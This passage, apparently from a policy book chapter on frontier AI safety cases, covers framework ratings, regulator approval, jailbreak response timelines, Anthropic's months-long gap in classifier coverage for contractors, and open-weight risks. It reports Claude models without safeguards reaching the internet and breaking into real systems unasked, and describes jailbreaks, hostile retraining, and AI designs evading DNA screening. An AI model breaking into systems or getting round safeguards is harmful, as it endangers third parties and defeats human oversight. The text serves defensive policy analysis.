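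Some of the best-informed readers of a safety case work for the company, so they need no special access, but they do need to feel safe reporting an error. The European Code lists protection against retaliation and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy among the signs of a healthy culture. In 2026, Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might violate its safety policy. These channels help only if the staff who know the product have read the safety case.

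### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

If most of a safety case is secret, the public has to rely more on the company's general promises. In December 2025, SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of such promises, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation, reasons and suggested improvements for each score.

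Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
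| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap between 18% and 54% suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, especially in governance. For example, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Both practices are familiar in banks, and companies can adopt them without solving a research problem.

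The top scores are lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the part a safety case most depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so copying the best competitor would not help much here.

SaferAI also found that companies kept discretion over the most important decisions. They wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who could veto a release. Some had weakened their commitments without explaining why. SaferAI concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This undermines laws such as California's, under which a company can be punished for violating its framework.

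The scores measure what companies have written down, and the team acknowledges that practice may differ. A company with strong safeguards but a thin document would score worse than one that ignores its good document. The team also checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and used its own judgement in scoring. Several of the frameworks have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework did not exist at the time.

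The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares company practice more broadly. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade, but OpenAI led in risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the most demanding of these laws. Neither ranking assesses whether a particular model is safe to release, so a company can come first in both with a poor safety case.

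### Whether a regulator should have to say yes

The argument for mandatory approval starts from the size and permanence of the possible harm. A fine deters when the company can pay for the damage and the victims can recover, but no developer could pay for an epidemic. Nor will a penalty deter a company that honestly believes its model is safe. Without mandatory approval, the people who decide whether to release a model also profit from releasing it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, criticizes the current arrangement, in which AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have government agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would place independent examiners inside the companies.

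Some AI companies now support government testing before release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release, because these models may have unfamiliar abilities and governments hold sensitive data that would help in testing them. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Large companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than new rivals can, so they have a commercial interest in supporting them. Their support is also only for testing, which a law can require without giving the tester the power to block a release.

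A common rule would help careful developers too. Anthropic says the strong safeguards it once planned for more dangerous models might be impossible to put in place without collective action. If every developer needed approval, none would lose customers by waiting for it.

The case against approval is that regulators would have no better evidence than the companies do. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low or that it is high, and longer trials have not settled the question. The company gives this as a reason for changing its own policy, not as an objection to licensing, but a licensing office would face the same difficulty. It might block every capable model if it insisted on proof of safety, and if it accepted the company's best guess, its approval would add little except reassurance, like the many sign-offs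 on the Nimrod's safety case.

Delaying a release also harms people. Hospitals and software companies cannot use a model to find their own security weaknesses until it is released, while criminals may be using another model from abroad. The British committee points out that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, many of them open-weight, so a national regulator cannot stop every model from reaching its citizens. Requiring a regulator to approve every change to the safeguards would also slow down fixes for jailbreaks.

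Whether a review justifies the delay depends largely on how often it would find a serious weakness. In the invented example from the chapter on risk estimates, weak safeguards leave 159 extra deaths a year and strong ones leave 2. Suppose a two-month review finds and repairs such a weakness in one release out of five, and nobody would otherwise have noticed it for a year. The average gain is 0.2 × 157, or about 31 lives per release, so the review is worthwhile unless two months of the model's benefits would save more than 31 people. If reviewers found such a weakness in only one release out of 100, the average gain would fall to between one and two lives, and the delay would be much harder to justify.

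The record so far suggests that outside testers find serious problems fairly often. But after AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, it could not verify OpenAI's fix. If a regulator had the right to test the final version and to hold the release until it had done so, it could have established within days whether the fix worked.

That is a good reason to give regulators a veto over the most capable models, based on a short list of things they can check, such as whether known jailbreaks still work and whether the safeguards described in the safety case are running in the product. It is a weaker reason to make them certify that the total risk is acceptable, because nobody can yet estimate that risk well. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider using safety cases to assess whether companies comply with future regulation. A narrow veto would let officials gain experience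 with safety cases before more depended on their judgement.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the regulator runs out of time. If the developer may then release the model, it has an incentive to submit a long and confusing case. If the developer must keep waiting, an understaffed regulator can block a model by doing nothing. One solution is to set a deadline of perhaps 30 days and pause it while the regulator waits for the developer to answer questions.

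## Keeping the case true after release, and models that cannot be recalled

A regulator that tests a model before release assesses it as it is at that time. The model may then stay in use for a year or more, and a safety case that was sound at release can become false during that period even if nobody changes the model.

New jailbreaks are the most familiar reason a safety case stops being true after release. Perhaps a few hundred people try to break the safeguards before release, but millions can afterwards. The number of attackers can also grow. In late 2025, suspected state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to attempt break-ins at about thirty organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns by September 2026. A developer who had estimated the number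 of attackers in 2025 would have needed a new estimate within a year.

Outsiders also build better tools around the model, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites one that gave help the underlying model would have restricted.

Finally, a change in settings can take the product outside the scope of the safety case, for example if the developer adds web access or exempts a new customer from the classifiers. Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, reached the internet through another company's misconfigured test environment and broke into real computer systems. This was not misuse, because nobody had asked the models to do it. But a safety case against misuse often assumes that versions without safeguards are isolated, and one wrong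 setting can make that assumption false.

### Three policies and a simulated failure

Clymer and colleagues address such changes with three policies. The developer tests the model and its safeguards before release, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps testing for as long as the model is in use. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, then within a month the developer improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

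To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and each is willing to spend a certain amount of time. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model is as helpful as it would be with no safeguards. The simulation is run many times to measure how often attacks succeed. Successes increase gradually, because someone who gets the jailbreak on the first day still has weeks or months of work ahead. With the paper's example numbers, the risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who responds within one month is in time.

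Other numbers can give a different answer. In the invented example from the chapter on risk estimates, novices make ten attempts a year, safeguards slow them tenfold, and the limit is 100 extra deaths a year. Suppose that a jailbreak removes the whole delay. If ten days of work with safeguards count as one day without them, the risk rises like this:

| Days since the jailbreak appeared | Expected deaths, as a yearly rate | Extra deaths compared with no AI |
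|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2 |
| 15 | 58 | 45 |
| 30 | 128 | 115 |
| 90 | 275 | 262 |
| 360 | 410 | 397 |

The rate passes the limit on about day 27, so a month would be slightly too slow. It climbs quickly because most attempts in this example last only 30 days, so many attackers finish within a month of getting the jailbreak. A developer has to run the simulation with its own threat model rather than adopt the paper's three months.

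The simulation measures time from when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month to respond starts only when it identifies the problem. A developer that takes ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and another month to respond would exceed the three months. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, although news of it could attract more. A repair cannot remove answers that attackers have already saved.

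A month is far too slow for most cyberattacks. At its fastest, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network in under five and a half hours, so even the daily retraining that Clymer and colleagues propose would usually come after the attack. A safety case for cyber misuse must therefore rely on measures that work during the attack, such as monitors that cut off a session, or on keeping the most dangerous abilities from the public.

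Some biological attacks may also be too fast. Anthropic expects novices to need help over weeks or months, but Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single conversation could get them past those. The developer can test this by giving some trial participants one session with an unguarded model and comparing them with participants who have access throughout.

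### Finding jailbreaks and agreeing when to restrict access

Bounties let a developer pay for a jailbreak before an attacker uses it. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and that more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Participants tried to get answers to eight harmful biological questions, using accounts that Anthropic could monitor and learn from. The company also paid specialists to search the dark web for jailbreaks, and for stolen access keys from organisations that it had exempted from the classifiers. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a month in which the bounty programme finds no new jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

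A developer can also look for misuse in the conversations themselves. In February, Anthropic said it had given less priority to searching stored conversations because the results were not actionable enough. In June, it began using self-assessment, in which a short instruction after each answer prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. Zhang and colleagues report that this revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

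On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. At ten million harmless conversations a day, that would be 100,000 false alarms, so people could read only the highest-priority flags. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for anything that both miss. A jailbreak that gets Claude to answer might also lead it to rate the answer as harmless, which weakens self-assessment as an independent layer of defense.

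Fast detection can matter more than fast repair. Suppose someone posts a new universal jailbreak every 30 days, and the developer takes five days to notice it and one day to fix it. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for six days out of every 30. Halving the repair time reduces this to 5.5 days, while halving the detection time reduces it to 3.5 days.

For jailbreaks that it could not fix at once, Anthropic planned in October 2024 to strengthen the safety instructions in the model's prompt as a stopgap. Its February 2026 report lists what determines the response, including how widely known the jailbreak is and how a fix would affect legitimate users, but the public version sets no deadline. A safety case needs one, because managers will be under pressure to wait, and the developer can set it by agreeing on triggers before release. An invented set might look like this:

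| Trigger | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak appears online | Block it, or have a weaker model answer the affected topics | 24 hours |
| The repair fails a new test | Restrict those topics to vetted users | 3 days |
| Estimated risk reaches half the limit | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict access | 30 days |
| Classifiers or logs stop working on any route to the model | Close that route | 1 hour |

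Each trigger needs a named person with the authority to act on it. Clymer and colleagues also suggest rehearsing the response before release, which would show whether the developer can close a route within an hour.

A trigger loses its value if the developer rewrites it when it is about to apply. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better. Mowshowitz argues that a developer should still honour a threshold it now thinks is mistaken, because that is the purpose of a commitment. A safety case that uses a revised trigger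 should at least state whether the old one would have applied.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report listed the main groups who could use the models without blocking classifiers: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, American officials with security clearances, and a few hundred other people. The list left out roughly 50,000 contractors.

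Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the classifiers had not run on traffic from contractors who worked for outside vendors on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the classifiers, until April 2026, according to The Next Web. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers would have caught reached a reviewer. The vendors did their own vetting, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

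Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap ended in the same month that Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the same platforms, in which contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use. Neither account connects the two failures.

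Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

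The sample of red-teaming transcripts is the weak point. Anthropic says an attacker could have taken a red-teaming job, where harmful questions would look normal. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, at 95% confidence up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been real misuse. Reading the other 348 would have taken a few people perhaps a week. The search could also have missed harmful transcripts. Anthropic could estimate how many by checking what share of its known red-teaming conversations the search had flagged.

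Anthropic raised its February rating from very low to low, saying that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a better reason for the change than anything in the transcripts, because the February argument had assumed that Anthropic knew every route to its models. The company now says it had not considered the feedback platforms.

A simple daily check could have exposed this gap, which a bounty would have missed because bounty hunters attack the version with classifiers. The developer tests every route to the model by sending a few requests that the classifiers ought to block, and an alarm sounds if any request gets an answer or leaves no log entry. A route that carries millions of exchanges without a flag should also raise suspicion. Both checks need a complete list of routes, which the developer can compile from its computing records,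 since even a forgotten route uses chips that someone pays for.

### What a safety case must show for an open-weight model

The feedback platforms could be fixed, but once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, it cannot monitor users, close accounts, repair safeguards or take the model back. Of Clymer and colleagues' three policies, only the test before release still protects anyone. The developer may learn from later tests that the model is dangerous, but the copies will stay in use.

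When the safety case for a hosted model expires, the developer can restrict the model until it has written a new case. The developer cannot restrict an open-weight model after release, so the safety case has to allow for every tool and training method that people may invent while the model is still worth using. The developer has three main lines of argument for such a case.

**The model stays safe after hostile retraining.** OpenAI tested this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, as an attacker might. For biology, they rewarded it for solving tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattack, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. The retrained versions did worse than OpenAI's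 o3, which the company had rated below its High level in both areas. However, gpt-oss might have slightly raised the biological ability available from open-weight models.

This was an inability argument with much stronger elicitation than usual, and it was the right test because refusals are easy to train away. It supported releasing a fairly weak model, but it could not support releasing one that is dangerous without its refusals. It also gave little evidence of what attackers could do with gpt-oss using later data and methods. The comparison with other open-weight models is also weak because the baseline shifts as new models are released.

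Moonshot, a Chinese company, left dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Moonshot published the model's parameters in November.

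The effect was probably so small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An attacker can also retrain the model on the missing material, much of which is public. The 81% is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum, and no developer could base an inability argument on it.

Removal may work better in biology, where an attacker depends more on particular facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of the training data of small models (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, but they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. A safety case built on removal must therefore show that an attacker cannot easily find the missing facts elsewhere.

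Results with specialised biological models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers then retrained the model on data from 110 harmful human viruses, and that it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Leaving out the data did not make the model permanently safe, though the modest gain suggests that it still hindered the researchers somewhat. Many such tools have even less protection. An analysis cited in the same review found that 61.5% of the biological AI tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

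### Whether society can absorb the harm

**Society can withstand the misuse.** In this third argument, the developer accepts that attackers will have the model's full abilities. In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, resilience lowers either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage from each success, though it does not make the AI model harder to misuse. In the invented example, an unguarded model causes 397 extra deaths a year, and the limit is 100. Defences would have to prevent about three-quarters of the harm, for instance by reducing the deaths per successful attack from 1,000 to 250.

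The developer needs evidence for that figure, and it can count only defences that work by the day of release, which excludes a government's plan to fund vaccines. For cyberattack, the developer could survey how many hospitals and power companies have installed the relevant patches, then have a red team attack a sample of them using the model without its safeguards. The weakest systems matter more than the average, because attackers choose their targets.

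Companies that make DNA to order can provide one of the most useful defences against biological weapons. An attacker who has designed a virus on a computer still needs the physical material, so these companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but works in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark on which every AI agent tested evaded such screening better than the median expert. A developer that relies on screening therefore has to test the screening against designs from its own model. The developer also has to consider attackers who make DNA on their own equipment.

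Since other organisations have to run these defences, a developer could strengthen the argument by funding them and delaying the release until independent testers had found that they work.

### What safeguards are worth when open models catch up

A closed model's safeguards may seem pointless if an open-weight model can match it within months. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one blogger already judged openly available models such as GLM 5.3 to be as capable as Mythos 5. Kimi's rise from 33% to 81% on a hacking test shows how much an open-weight developer can gain in one generation, even when it tries to hold back attack skills.

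In the invented example, strong safeguards prevent 395 more deaths a year than no safeguards would. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, they prevent about 198 deaths and then no more, because attackers can switch to that model. The process repeats with the next, more capable closed model. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay the public's exposure to each new level of ability by six months, and the value of that delay depends on what people do with it.

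The best argument for the delay comes from computer security, where a repair can remove a danger permanently. Anthropic withheld its Mythos models from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access so they could secure important software. The Next Web reported that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If defenders fix a flaw before an open-weight model matches Mythos's capabilities, that model's users cannot exploit it.

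Critics reply that defenders do not use the time well enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws, which counted 217 as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Small organisations that were not invited may get no early help and then face attackers who have an open-weight model. In biology, a few months is too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

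Closed models may also help shorten the delay. Other developers can train their models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the copy may have similar abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic now shortens and rewrites the reasoning Fable 5 shows users, to make its answers less useful for distillation. When the company trained other models on the altered text, their gains in coding and cyberattack skills clearly fell, but the results for biology were mixed. The August report describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

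On this evidence, the delay is useful against cyberattacks if defenders get early access and have the staff to make repairs. For biology, it mostly postpones the danger, unless governments use successive delays to complete work that takes longer than a single delay, such as improving DNA screening. The developer of a closed model should therefore estimate in its safety case how long the delay will last, state what defenders will finish in that time, and include a claim that outsiders cannot cheaply copy the model's dangerous abilities from its answers.
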